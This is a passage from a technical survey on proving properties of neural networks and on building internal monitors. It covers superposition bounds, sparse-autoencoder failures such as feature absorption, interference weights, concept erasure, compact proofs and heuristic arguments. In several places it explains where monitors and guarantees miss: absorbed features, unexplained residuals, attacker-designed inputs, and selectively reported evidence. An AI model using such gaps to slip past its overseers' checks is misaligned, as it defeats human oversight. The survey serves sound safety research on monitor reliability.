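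The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the three parts of this sum the signal, the cross-talk and the residual. The overlap w₁ · w₂ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Let μ be the largest overlap between any two directions, ignoring its sign. Cross-talk can lower the reading by at most μ times the summed strengths of the other features, and the residual can lower it by at most its own length, ‖e‖. Therefore

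f₁ ≤ r₁ + μ(|f₂| + … + |fₙ|) + ‖e‖.

If the right-hand side is below the strength at which the feature counts as present, the feature is ruled out. The check also works for a whole set of inputs if an upper bound on the reading replaces r₁ and the limits on the other two terms hold throughout the set. The check is sound but imprecise, because it assumes that every other active feature lowers the reading as much as possible and that the residual points exactly opposite to w₁.

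Suppose every feature is either on (strength 1) or off (strength 0), with no residual and overlaps of at most 0.05. If up to k other features are on, the reading is at least 1 − 0.05k for a feature that is on and at most 0.05k for one that is off. A check that never misses a feature that is on must raise an alarm at every reading of 1 − 0.05k or more.

| Other active features (k) | Lowest reading if present | Highest reading if absent | Result |
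|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | exact |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.45 | exact |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | false alarms possible at 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.75 | false alarms possible from 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 20 | 0 | 1.00 | clears only negative readings |

With k = 20, even an activation with no active features sets off the alarm, because its reading is 0.

These are worst cases. If the overlaps were all 0.05 in size but had random signs, the cross-talk from 20 active features would typically be about 0.05 × √20, or 0.22, so a threshold of 0.5 would seldom be wrong. But this is a statistical claim, and it depends on which features tend to be active together.

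The second example is the pentagon. Each direction is 72 degrees from its two neighbours, an overlap of 0.31, and 144 degrees from the other two directions, an overlap of −0.81. If at most one other feature is active, these are the possible readings:

| Other active feature | Feature present | Feature absent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| A neighbour | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| A non-neighbour | 0.19 | −0.81 |

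The threshold has to be 0.19 or lower if the check is never to miss the feature, so a neighbour that is active alone causes a false alarm. Raising the threshold above 0.31 would remove these false alarms, but the check would then miss the feature whenever a non-neighbour was active too.

If strengths cannot be negative, only features with a negative overlap can hide another feature, while those with a positive overlap can cause false alarms. We can therefore tighten the bound by leaving out positive overlaps. However, Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tended to learn negative overlaps where possible, which helps reconstruction but is bad for a monitor. When only one feature is active, a negative overlap pushes the other readings below zero, and the ReLU then removes the error.

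### Using the whole activation

The check on the pentagon fails partly because it reduces the activation to one number. With on/off features and at most two active, there are 16 possible combinations, and each produces a different point in the plane, so a check that used both coordinates could identify the active features exactly.

This stops working if strengths can vary. Two non-neighbours at strength 1 add up to 0.62 times the direction of the feature between them, so no method can distinguish their combined activation from that of the middle feature alone at strength 0.62. Shi and colleagues give a similar example with three features spaced 120 degrees apart. If all three are equally active, they cancel out, and the activation is the same as when none is active. Even a perfect decoder therefore needs a limit on how many features are active.

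Larger layers leave more room, but overlaps can only shrink so far. By a result called the Welch bound, n directions in d dimensions must have a largest overlap of at least

μ ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))),

which is close to 1/√d when n is much larger than d. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, this is about 1/64. Even with the best possible arrangement, the check for on/off features would thus be exact only up to about 32 other active features, and doubling that number would require four times as many dimensions.

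Better linear readings would not help much. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that any single linear map that recovers all features, for every allowed combination, needs a number of dimensions that grows almost with the square of the number of active features. If the directions satisfy suitable conditions, methods that search for a sparse combination of features to explain the activation need far fewer dimensions, a number that grows only in proportion to the number of active features, apart from a logarithmic factor. Such a search could be a sound check if it ruled out a feature only when no allowed combination that includes the feature can produce the activation. It would take more computation than a projection and would still need a correct list of directions.

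### Where the directions come from

The bound assumes that the list of features (the *dictionary*) is complete, that their directions are known, and that there is a limit on how strongly the other features are active. Researchers choose the features themselves in a toy network, but in a language model they have to estimate them, usually with a *sparse autoencoder*.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions from a long list. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives a standard version. From an activation h, the encoder computes a longer list of numbers, z = ReLU(Wh + b), whose entries are called *latents*. The decoder multiplies each latent by a learned direction and adds up the results to obtain a reconstruction h′. Training minimises

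‖h − h′‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …),

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second keeps most latents at zero. The number λ sets the balance between them. Nobody tells the autoencoder what the latents should represent, so researchers label them afterwards by examining the inputs on which each one is active.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has learned the right directions. Shi and colleagues review an experiment that used artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents, explained about 67% of the variance when all features were active equally often. Yet only three of the true directions had a close match (a cosine above 0.8) among the learned ones. When some features were much more common than others, 7 to 9% had a match, and nearly all of these were among the most frequent.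 Results varied widely between architectures, and another type recovered 99.9% of the directions when all features were equally frequent. The artificial data also lacked the correlations found in real text. Still, the bias towards frequent features is worrying for safety, because the behaviours a monitor should catch may be rare.

A slight error in the estimated direction also weakens the guarantee. If the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the true one, a feature of strength 1 contributes only 0.8 to the reading, and the features that overlap with the estimated direction may not be the ones that overlap with the true direction. Correcting the bound for this requires knowing the size of the error.

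High scores on real language models are not conclusive either. In tests described by Shi and colleagues, researchers froze parts of an autoencoder at their random starting values, or let its directions move only slightly from them, and trained the rest. Using written descriptions of the resulting latents, a language model could predict when they were active almost as well as it could for fully trained latents, with a score of 0.87 compared with 0.90. Trained directions did clearly better in a separate test, which used latents to control how a model completes a sentence with the right name.

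Some errors would remain even with unlimited training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them. The autoencoder may also split one feature into several similar latents. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested publicly available autoencoders for Meta's language model Llama 3.1 and had difficulty distinguishing features on similar themes. They note that the training doesn't restrict how similar two features can be. A single pair of near-duplicates brings μ close to 1, which makes the bound useless for every feature in the dictionary. It is then better to add up the k largest overlaps of the feature in question, but this doesn't help if that feature has near-duplicates itself.

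### Feature absorption

Even a latent with a sensible label can be inactive when its feature is present. This happens in *feature absorption*, which *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) illustrates with the concepts "India" and "Asia". Every mention of India is also a mention of Asia, so an autoencoder that represents both faithfully must activate two latents. It can activate only one if it learns a latent for India that also carries the information about Asia, and another that means "Asia, except India".

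The training objective penalizes the total strength of the latents, which favors combining a general feature and a specific one into a single latent. Suppose the two features have directions a and b at right angles, each with strength 1. Two separate latents have a total strength of 2. A single latent along a + b reconstructs the activation equally well with a strength of √2, about 1.41. The penalty is therefore smaller for the combined latent, and the latent for the general feature stays at zero.

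This is the more dangerous kind of error for a one-sided check because it produces a miss. The bound on f₁ may be valid for the way the autoencoder divides up the activation, and f₁ may in fact be zero, even though the property is present. Someone who relied on the "Asia" latent to rule out mentions of Asia would wrongly clear texts about India.

Absorption can also hide specific features. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied when it is cheaper to represent a family of related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, with one shared direction for "fruit". If m of the specific concepts are active, sharing saves m − 1 penalties of size λ (here a fixed amount per active latent) but adds a reconstruction error of α² for each concept, where α measures how much the concepts differ from the shared direction. Sharing is therefore cheaper when

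λ > α²m / (m − 1).

On synthetic data, the change occurred within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings that the researchers tested.

Researchers often measure absorption in language models using the first letter of a word, because the correct answer is known. They train a probe for "starts with S", find the main latents for this property, and look for words that the probe detects but these latents miss. If another latent is active on such a word and points in a similar direction to the probe, it has probably absorbed the feature. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a latent that misses three of ten words starting with S. Other latents cover all three, so the absorption rate is 30%. If this latent were used to check for the property, it would detect only 70% of the words. The probe still detects the missed words, so a direction trained on labelled examples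 is the safer choice when the feature is known in advance.

Larger dictionaries don't solve the problem. SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark that Shi and colleagues describe, compared more than 200 autoencoders on two small language models. Going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction for every architecture but worsened absorption for all except the Matryoshka design. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* reports that allowing fewer active latents also tends to increase absorption. This conflicts with the bound, which becomes tighter when fewer features are active.

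Autoencoders also do worse than probes when the features are known for certain. In a model trained on chess game records, individual latents scored 0.48 for identifying properties of the board, while linear probes scored 0.98. The model clearly represented the board, but much of this information was missing from individual latents.

### What the residual may contain

The last term of the bound is the length of the residual. Shi and colleagues report that Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. If 35% is unexplained, the residual's length is typically about 59% (√0.35) of the activation's distance from the average activation.

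Leaving 35% of an activation's squared length unexplained is far too much for a useful worst-case bound. If 50 active features of strength 1, nearly at right angles to each other, account for the other 65%, the residual has a length of √(50 × 0.35/0.65), or about 5.2. Even without any cross-talk, another feature of strength 1 could then be ruled out only if its reading were below −4.2. In 4,096 dimensions, a residual in a random direction would typically change the reading by only 5.2/64, or about 0.08.

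But *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found structure in what autoencoders failed to reconstruct in Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. The residuals of GemmaScope, a public collection of general-purpose autoencoders, still contained substantial linear structure that a dictionary could in principle have captured. Autoencoders trained only on clinical text left smaller residuals with less of this structure. Restricting a guarantee to one domain may therefore make the residual term smaller, but the guarantee would then cover only that domain.

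Adding latents reduces the unexplained variance only up to a point. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues cite a fitted formula in which the unexplained share of the variance is 0.186 + 2.708 × N^(−0.317) for a dictionary with N latents. A million latents would leave 22% unexplained, and an infinite number would still leave 18.6%, although this limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes measured. One proposed explanation is that activations contain a dense component that no short list of directions can describe. Features that follow a curve in activation space rather than a straight line are also hard to capture.

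Letting more latents be active at once also reduces the residual. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the residual for the text model Gemma 3 4B fell from 0.28 to 0.22 when the number of active latents rose from 32 to 128. But with overlaps of 1/64, the same change would raise the allowance for cross-talk from about 0.5 to 2, so the overall bound could get worse.

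A small residual can also have a large effect on what a model does. In a 2026 experiment described by Shi and colleagues, researchers split a language model's vector for each concept into a small component, made from up to 16 directions closely linked to the model's choice of words, and a remainder. The small component typically held 6 to 7% of the variance. Replacing it with the same component from another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while replacing the remainder did so in 5%. The experiment used proprietary models, and the survey found no independent replication. If the result holds more widely, an autoencoder could explain 93% of the variance and still leave out the part that determines what the model does.

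### Listing every feature

Elhage and colleagues saw a complete list of a model's features as a promising way to get safety guarantees. With such a list, researchers could check every feature, including ones nobody had thought to look for. A statement such as "no feature does X" would then cover the whole model instead of only the cases someone had tested.

A model that understands the world will probably need to represent bad behaviour, for instance to follow the plot of a novel about a fraud. A "deception" feature is therefore not alarming in itself. The useful claim would be that no such feature takes part in certain circuits. Establishing this would require a complete list of connections as well as features.

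The paper considers three ways to get a complete list of features: building models without superposition, extracting the features from an ordinary model afterwards, or combining the two. A simple penalty on hidden activations removes superposition from the toy networks but makes them less accurate, and the researchers expected a large loss of performance in real models. Most later work has followed the second route. Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million latents for a single layer, and the company said the features it found were orders of magnitude short of a complete set. Nobody could tell when the list was finished without a precise definition of a complete set, and Ronge and colleagues point out that Anthropic never gave one.

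A more basic objection is that the plan relies on what critics call the *strong feature hypothesis*, which holds that a model's entire computation consists of features that each have their own direction and a meaning people can understand. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that many features have directions. A list of features could rule something out only if the strong hypothesis held without exception.

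A model may not have a definitive list of features, and such a list might not cover everything the model tends to do. Researchers partly choose how many latents an autoencoder has. A small autoencoder trained on playing cards might learn 17 latents, one for each suit and rank, while a larger one might learn 52, one for each card. The longer list isn't more complete, and with enough latents an autoencoder could memorise its training examples. Some quantities inside a model may also be intermediate results that make sense only within a particular calculation, like temporary variables in a program. And a model can have a tendency without representing it anywhere. A recommendation system might favour one company's products because of thousands of small weights, though nothing inside it stands for "favour this company". If deception worked like this, even a complete list of features would not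 contain it.

These arguments show that the hypothesis could fail, but not that it does fail for any particular safety-relevant behaviour. A proof of absence still has to rule out the possibility that it fails.

Labels can also mislead because, as Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) found in *What is Missing?*, neurons in image classifiers often become more active when a concept is absent. For example, a classifier can support the class "Irish setter" by detecting that the snouts of other breeds are missing. A monitor that treats low activation as evidence of absence would be wrong about such a neuron, because its activation is lower when the concept is present.

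### Interference between connections

To show that a feature plays no part in a circuit, researchers need to examine its connections to other features. They can calculate the *virtual weight* between a feature in one layer and one in a later layer by following the model's weights from the first feature's direction to the second's. But overlapping directions distort these weights too. Suppose feature A has no effect on feature B, while feature C has an effect of 2 on B. If the directions of A and C overlap by 0.05, the virtual weight from A to B is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, although this connection serves no purpose in the model.

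Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections *interference weights*. They trained two copies of a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, starting from different random values. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. The useful weights were also mostly larger, but in a more realistic toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the two kinds overlapped in size. The researchers had seen a similar overlap in a small language model, for a feature that responds to base64, a way of encoding data as text. They call their results preliminary and advise low confidence in them.

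As in the pentagon, the overlap means that a threshold low enough to catch every useful connection also catches interference, so a check for dangerous circuits would raise many false alarms. One could instead delete each weight in turn and see whether the model gets worse, since removing interference should do no harm. This becomes impractical in large models because two layers with 10 million features each have 10¹⁴ possible connections to test. Estimates that need less computation, such as a connection's average effect, looked promising in the toy networks but come with no guarantee.

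Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that alignment researchers can ignore interference weights, because these weights don't help the model and training doesn't favour them. But they are not fully convinced, and they suggest that whether it is possible to analyse the circuits of a whole model may depend on the answer. A strict guarantee must still account for interference weights, because they affect the model's calculations and an attacker could use even an accidental connection. They may be one reason why specially designed inputs can fool neural networks.

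### Removing a concept instead of ruling it out

Another approach is to change the activations so that a probe can no longer find the concept. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a method for this, least-squares concept erasure. Suppose each input belongs to a class, for example texts about a man or texts about a woman, and a linear predictor computes b + WX from the activation X to predict the class. *LEACE* proves that no linear predictor can do better than a constant prediction, for any convex loss (the measure of prediction error), if and only if the average activation is the same in every class.

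If all classes have the same average activation, no linear predictor can do better than the best constant prediction on a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the usual loss for training probes. By Jensen's inequality, a predictor's average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at its average prediction for that class. A linear predictor's average prediction for a class is its prediction for the class's average activation, so it is the same for every class. Always predicting that value therefore does at least as well as the linear predictor. Conversely, if the class averages differ, some linear predictor has a lower cross-entropy loss than any constant prediction.

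To make the averages equal, the method first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. It then removes the directions that correlate with the class and reverses the rescaling. Of all linear edits that make the averages equal, including those that add a constant shift, this one changes the activations least in mean squared distance.

Unlike the bound on a feature's strength, this guarantee concerns averages over a population of inputs, so it cannot rule out the feature in any individual input. It also doesn't prevent every useful linear reading. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that even when two classes have equal averages, a linear score may still rank members of one above members of the other more often than chance.

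A concept can remain perfectly recoverable after linear erasure. For example, let the activations be (x₁, x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the concept be the sign of x₁ × x₂. The concept is positive at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have the average (0, 0), so no linear predictor beats a constant under a convex loss. The erasure method therefore leaves the activations unchanged, and multiplying x₁ by x₂ still recovers the concept.

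A linear score with a threshold can still recover part of the erased concept. The rule "positive if x₁ + x₂ > 1" identifies half of the positive cases with no false alarms, so its accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for a constant guess. This is consistent with the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. A monitor that compares a reading with a threshold may therefore still detect a concept after erasure.

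The network itself can recover the rest. Two ReLUs in the next layer are enough, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) equals 2 when the signs of x₁ and x₂ match and 0 when they differ. *LEACE* also describes *concept scrubbing*, which applies the erasure at every layer in turn. In this example, erasure at the next layer would give the two ReLU outputs the same sum for every input. But their difference would still be 2 or −2 when the signs match and 0 when they differ, so a later layer could recover the concept perfectly.

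## Turning an explanation of a model into a proof

Intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds use a network's weights but no knowledge of how the network solves its task. Someone with this knowledge can sometimes prove more with less computation, because they know which details matter. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability seek this knowledge by reverse engineering the weights into an algorithm that people can understand. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned such explanations into guarantees about a network's accuracy over all its inputs.

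A compact proof relies on a program called a *verifier*. The verifier receives the network's weights θ and an explanation π, and returns a number V(θ, π) such that

V(θ, π) ≤ the network's true accuracy

for every network and every explanation, including false explanations. As Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, point out, the verifier cannot take the explanation's word for anything, since the explanation might simply claim an accuracy of 100%. The verifier has to check whatever it uses against the weights. A bad explanation therefore leads to a low bound but never to a false one.

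Two verifiers need no explanation of the network. One always returns 0 as its lower bound on accuracy, which is sound but useless. The other runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but is infeasible for most networks. A good explanation should allow a bound close to the true accuracy with much less computation than the second verifier needs.

The proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument, written only once, that the verifier's bound is valid for any network. The second is the record of the verifier's calculations for one particular network. The second part is usually far longer, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of floating-point operations (additions, multiplications and so on) in these calculations.

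The studies below are about accuracy, but the same form of proof works for any formally defined score. For example, a proof could bound the share of inputs on which a reading stays below a threshold.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting values, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer with one attention head and no ReLUs. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

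The networks solve the task by attending mostly to the largest number and copying it. Each increase of 1 in a number raises its attention score by about 1.24, so after the softmax it gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. In the list 5, 40, 41, 7, the attention head gives about 77% of its attention to 41 and most of the rest to 40. Attending fully to a number raises its score as an answer by about 22 points relative to the other answers, so in this list 41 leads 40 by about 12 points. The last number in the list also affects the scores directly, bypassing the head, but typically by only 2 or 3 points.

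The brute-force proof uses none of this and runs the network on every list. There are 64⁴ lists, or about 17 million, and checking them takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. Each additional number in the list would multiply the number of lists by 64, and the researchers found this proof feasible only for lists of up to four numbers.

A much shorter proof splits the computation into three parts: how much attention each number gets, what the head copies from it, and the direct effect of the last number. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position, so a mixture of several small numbers cannot do more harm than the worst of them alone. To certify the list 5, 50, 20, 12, the verifier only needs to check lists that contain 50 and 12 together with only 5s or only 20s. In general, it only needs to consider lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and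 one other. It assumes the least favourable order and looks up the effect of each part in precomputed tables. This takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly 4 million times fewer than brute force.

The average lower bound on accuracy from this proof is 95.31%. The verifier counts a list as wrong unless it can show that the network gets it right. It therefore counts 4.69% of lists as wrong, mostly false alarms, when the true figure is 0.08%.

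Even shorter proofs do not check every combination of three numbers. If the largest number exceeds the others by enough, the verifier can treat all the smaller numbers as one group and assume the worst member of the group. The verifier also takes the worst case of each part separately, which can make the bound far too low. Suppose one part contributes y, which lies between 0 and 10, and another contributes −y plus an error between −1 and 1. The separate minima are 0 and −11, which gives a lower bound of −11, although the sum can never fall below −1. To fix this, the verifier can move the average of the second part, −y, into the first part before taking the minima. The first part is then always 0, the second is at least −1, and the bound is exact. In the networks, this change raised the average bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

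### Proof length, tightness and what remains unexplained

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on each of the 151 networks. They measured tightness by dividing the proven bound by the true accuracy, so a value of 1 means that the bound equals the true accuracy. Since the true accuracy is almost 100%, the average bounds in the table are close to these ratios.

The *unexplained dimensionality* of a proof measures how much of the network the proof leaves unexplained. It is the number of free parameters one would still need to describe the network's behaviour fully if the proof's assumptions about its structure were correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs a score for each of 64 answers on each of 64⁴ lists, which makes 64⁵, or 2³⁰, numbers. The proof that splits the network into parts needs only the entries of three 64 × 64 tables and two smaller tables for the effects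 of position. That makes 12,800 numbers, and the nearest power of two is 2¹⁴.

| Proof | Operations | Average bound | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| At most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Small numbers grouped | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Grouped, with a simplified attention table | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Grouped, with a cruder error bound for that table | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

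Shorter proofs generally had looser bounds and fewer unexplained dimensions. The first step eliminates nearly all of the computation and loosens the bound by less than 5 percentage points. The next reduces computation by another factor of 16 but loosens the bound by 25 points. The proofs in the last two rows save no operations at this size, though they describe the network with fewer numbers. The researchers call the relation between proof length and unexplained dimensionality suggestive. Unexplained dimensionality is also calculated as if the proof's assumptions were true, so it measures how much an explanation leaves open without testing whether the explanation is right.

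The tightness of the bound tests how well the explanation fits the network. According to the explanation, attention depends on the size of the number attended to and hardly at all on the last number in the list. If it didn't depend on the last number at all, every row of the attention table would be the same. In the trained networks, this pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest one. Among proofs that rely on this simplification, bounds tended to be tighter for networks that fitted it better, even though the proofs were equally long. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, differences in fit accounted for 41% of the variance in tightness.

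### Why small errors add up to a loose bound

An explanation rarely accounts for every weight. A proof must also cover the unexplained part, and without further knowledge of that part, it has to be based on the worst effect that part could have. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key obstacle to compact proofs.

The attention table, for example, is the product of four matrices. Replacing this product with its single dominant pattern causes only a small error. But multiplying out the matrices makes the proof longer, so the researchers also tried simplifying each matrix separately. They then had to assume that the four errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial.

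Suppose each of the four matrices is the sum of a main part, which stretches a vector by a factor of at most 1, and a remainder, which stretches it by at most 0.1. In the worst case, each remainder feeds into the main part of the next matrix, and the total error from dropping the remainders can be as large as 1.1⁴ − 1, or about 0.46. If the remainders instead act only on directions that the main parts map to zero, all the terms that mix the two vanish, and the error is at most 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. A proof can use the smaller bound only if it shows that the remainders are confined to those directions.

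For a well-understood mechanism, there may be a short reason why they don't. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason for what looks like noise, even when the errors are harmless in practice. More layers would make this worse, for the same reason that interval bounds loosen with depth.

### Modular addition and group operations

The transformers that find the largest number have no ReLU layers, which cause much of the difficulty in ordinary networks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer with 512 ReLUs that adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2, as on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles, but had treated the ReLU layer as a black box.

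Yip and colleagues found that this layer approximates an integral. Most neurons respond to a single frequency k, and each has its own phase φ. For a possible answer c, a neuron contributes the height of the curve

ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ)

at its phase, multiplied by a weight. This is the area of a rectangle whose width is the weight. If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, the rectangles together approximate the area under the whole curve, which is ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)). This is largest when c is the correct answer. (The frequency k here includes a factor of 2π/59.)

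The explanation leads to a simple error bound. The researchers split each ReLU into a linear half, which is easy to handle separately, and an absolute-value half. The curve for the second half never has a slope steeper than 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's phase the rectangle's height is off by at most 2d. Adding up these errors takes one pass over the neurons. The result doesn't depend on a, b or c, so a single calculation covers all 3,481 pairs of inputs and all 59 answers. A further term covers small deviations from the pattern of phases. The network used four main frequencies, with the following errors relative to the average size of the integral:

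| Frequency | Actual error | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The bounds are below 1, so they are informative about the layer, but they are more than ten times the actual errors. They are loose because the proof adds up the errors of all rectangles as if none cancelled, though too much area in one place partly cancels too little in another. The researchers didn't know how to account for this efficiently. A relative error of 0.5 in the hidden layer also doesn't guarantee that the network gives the right answer.

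To see whether the explanation held more widely, Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron not dominated by a constant had the same main frequency in its input and output. These networks had 358 main frequencies in total, and the integral was a good approximation for 295 of them, with all measured errors below 0.1. The median bound for these 295 was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive bound that doesn't use the explanation.

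Wu and colleagues studied a harder task with a one-layer ReLU network. The inputs are two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and the network has to output the rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. Their verifier uses the explanation to build an idealised network. It bounds the margin between the idealised network's score for the correct answer and its next-highest score, then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the difference is too small to change which answer scores highest, the real network must also be right. According to the explanation, the idealised network treats all inputs symmetrically, so the margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs and needs to be calculated only once.

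The proof ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the trained networks. The other networks may be just as accurate, since a low bound can also mean that the explanation doesn't fit the network. Two earlier teams had proposed conflicting explanations of how such networks work, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from either explanation without using brute force. This is perhaps the best evidence so far that compact proofs can settle disagreements about what a network is doing.

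The researchers could use brute force in all three studies, so they knew the true accuracy or error. The method would be most valuable where brute force is impossible, but nobody has shown that it works there. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares four interpretability methods and rates compact proofs highly because they reward explanations that are both accurate and simple. But it also describes getting informative bounds for much larger models, where superposition adds noise, as an open problem. The evidence comes from a small circle of researchers. Gross co-wrote all three studies, and Jaburi co-wrote the one on rearrangements.

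### Testing an explanation layer by layer

A researcher can also test an explanation on a sample of inputs, which takes much less effort than a proof. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four conditions, which they call axioms, for saying that an explanation matches a network. Their framework treats the explanation as a program with the same number of steps as the network. One function translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations. Each axiom has to hold for all but a share ε of inputs:

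- **Prefix equivalence:** after any number of steps, the network's translated activation equals the program's state.
- **Component equivalence:** each step of the program, starting from the network's own translated activation, gives the network's next translated activation.
- **Prefix replaceability:** replacing the first steps of the network with those of the program leaves the output unchanged.
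- **Component replaceability:** replacing any single step leaves the output unchanged.

The researchers applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₁", and up to five variables. In their explanation, the first layer reads the clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer test various ways of setting the variables to true or false. The network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

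The first layer matched the explanation on every test formula as long as the order of the two parts of a clause didn't matter. For the 34 neurons, ε was 18% when the researchers described them with small decision trees and 31% with a simpler description. Yet when the researchers replaced these steps of the network with the explanation, the simpler description changed at most 0.3% of outputs and the decision trees up to 1.3%. An explanation can therefore predict the output well while being wrong about the internal state, which is a serious weakness for monitoring that state.

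All four axioms were tested on sampled formulas rather than proved. Each ε is a 95% confidence upper limit for formulas drawn in the same way as the test set, so it is a statistical guarantee like the one based on 300 test cases. The study also contains some worst-case calculations from the weights that hold for every formula of this form. One shows that the final token's attention in the first layer is always nearly uniform, with each token receiving between 2.09% and 2.85%. Another shows that the second variable in a clause always gives most of its attention to its own clause, except in the first clause, where the rest goes to an uninformative opening bracket. The researchers also used the solver Z3 to check whether the explanation's neuron descriptions would evaluate all formulas correctly, but this check does not test the network itself.

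Whether an explanation passes the axioms also depends on how strictly one defines a match. For a network that performs modular addition, Palumbo and colleagues found a perfect match at the second step when they treated states as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. When they instead compared the numbers rounded to one decimal place, ε was 1, the worst possible value.

Testing each step separately is not enough, because errors can accumulate. If each step fails to match on at most 1% of inputs, then ten steps are guaranteed to match together on at least 90% of inputs, but for 100 steps this lower bound falls to zero. If the failures were independent, 100 steps would still match on about 37% of inputs (0.99¹⁰⁰), but a proof cannot assume independence. The axioms therefore also include tests of sequences of steps.

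### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has proposed making such assumptions openly. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes *heuristic arguments*, which estimate a quantity by presuming that its parts are independent unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. The estimate has no guarantee, and anyone who finds a connection between the parts can revise it. Gross and colleagues suggest that this approach might avoid the accumulation of worst-case errors.

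Suppose two neurons are each active on 10% of inputs, and a network misbehaves when both are active. These figures prove only that the network misbehaves on between 0% and 10% of inputs. The presumption of independence gives an estimate of 10% × 10%, or 1%. Now suppose a researcher notices that a certain word, found in 5% of inputs, always activates both neurons. Each neuron is active on about 5.3% of the remaining inputs, so presuming independence there adds only about 0.3 percentage points. The revised estimate is 5.3%, more than five times the first, but the proven upper limit is still 10%.

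The main argument for this approach is that it doesn't have to explain why structure is absent. A proof has to show why thousands of small errors don't reinforce one another, whereas a heuristic argument presumes they don't until someone finds a pattern. In the modular addition results, the actual errors were less than a tenth of the bounds proven by worst-case reasoning, which leaves much room for improvement. This doesn't show that a heuristic estimate would have been accurate.

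Heuristic arguments might also help with events that are too rare to test for. If two independent conditions each hold for one input in 10,000, both hold for one in 100 million. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, a developer would have to test about 300 million random inputs and find none where both conditions hold. The heuristic estimate needs only the two separate rates, which are much easier to measure.

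But the estimate can be too low, and there is no limit to how much a later discovery could raise it. Training creates many unidentified connections between a network's parts, because the parts have to work together. If a dangerous behaviour depends on such a connection, the presumption of independence will understate the behaviour's probability until someone finds the connection. An attacker who designs inputs to activate both neurons at once makes the original estimate irrelevant.

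The estimate from a heuristic argument also depends on which evidence is included, since adding a true fact can move it in either direction, whereas adding a true fact to a proof cannot make its conclusion false. Someone who wants a model to look safe could report only the connections that lower the estimate. A heuristic argument therefore cannot clear a case as a sound check can, although it could help developers decide which unproven cases to investigate first.

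## Monitors built from recorded activations

A developer can build a monitor without analysing a network's weights, by recording what the network does on familiar data and raising an alarm when it does something else. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on reference data, usually the training set, and keep the inputs it classifies correctly.
2. Record the activation of each of these inputs at a chosen layer.
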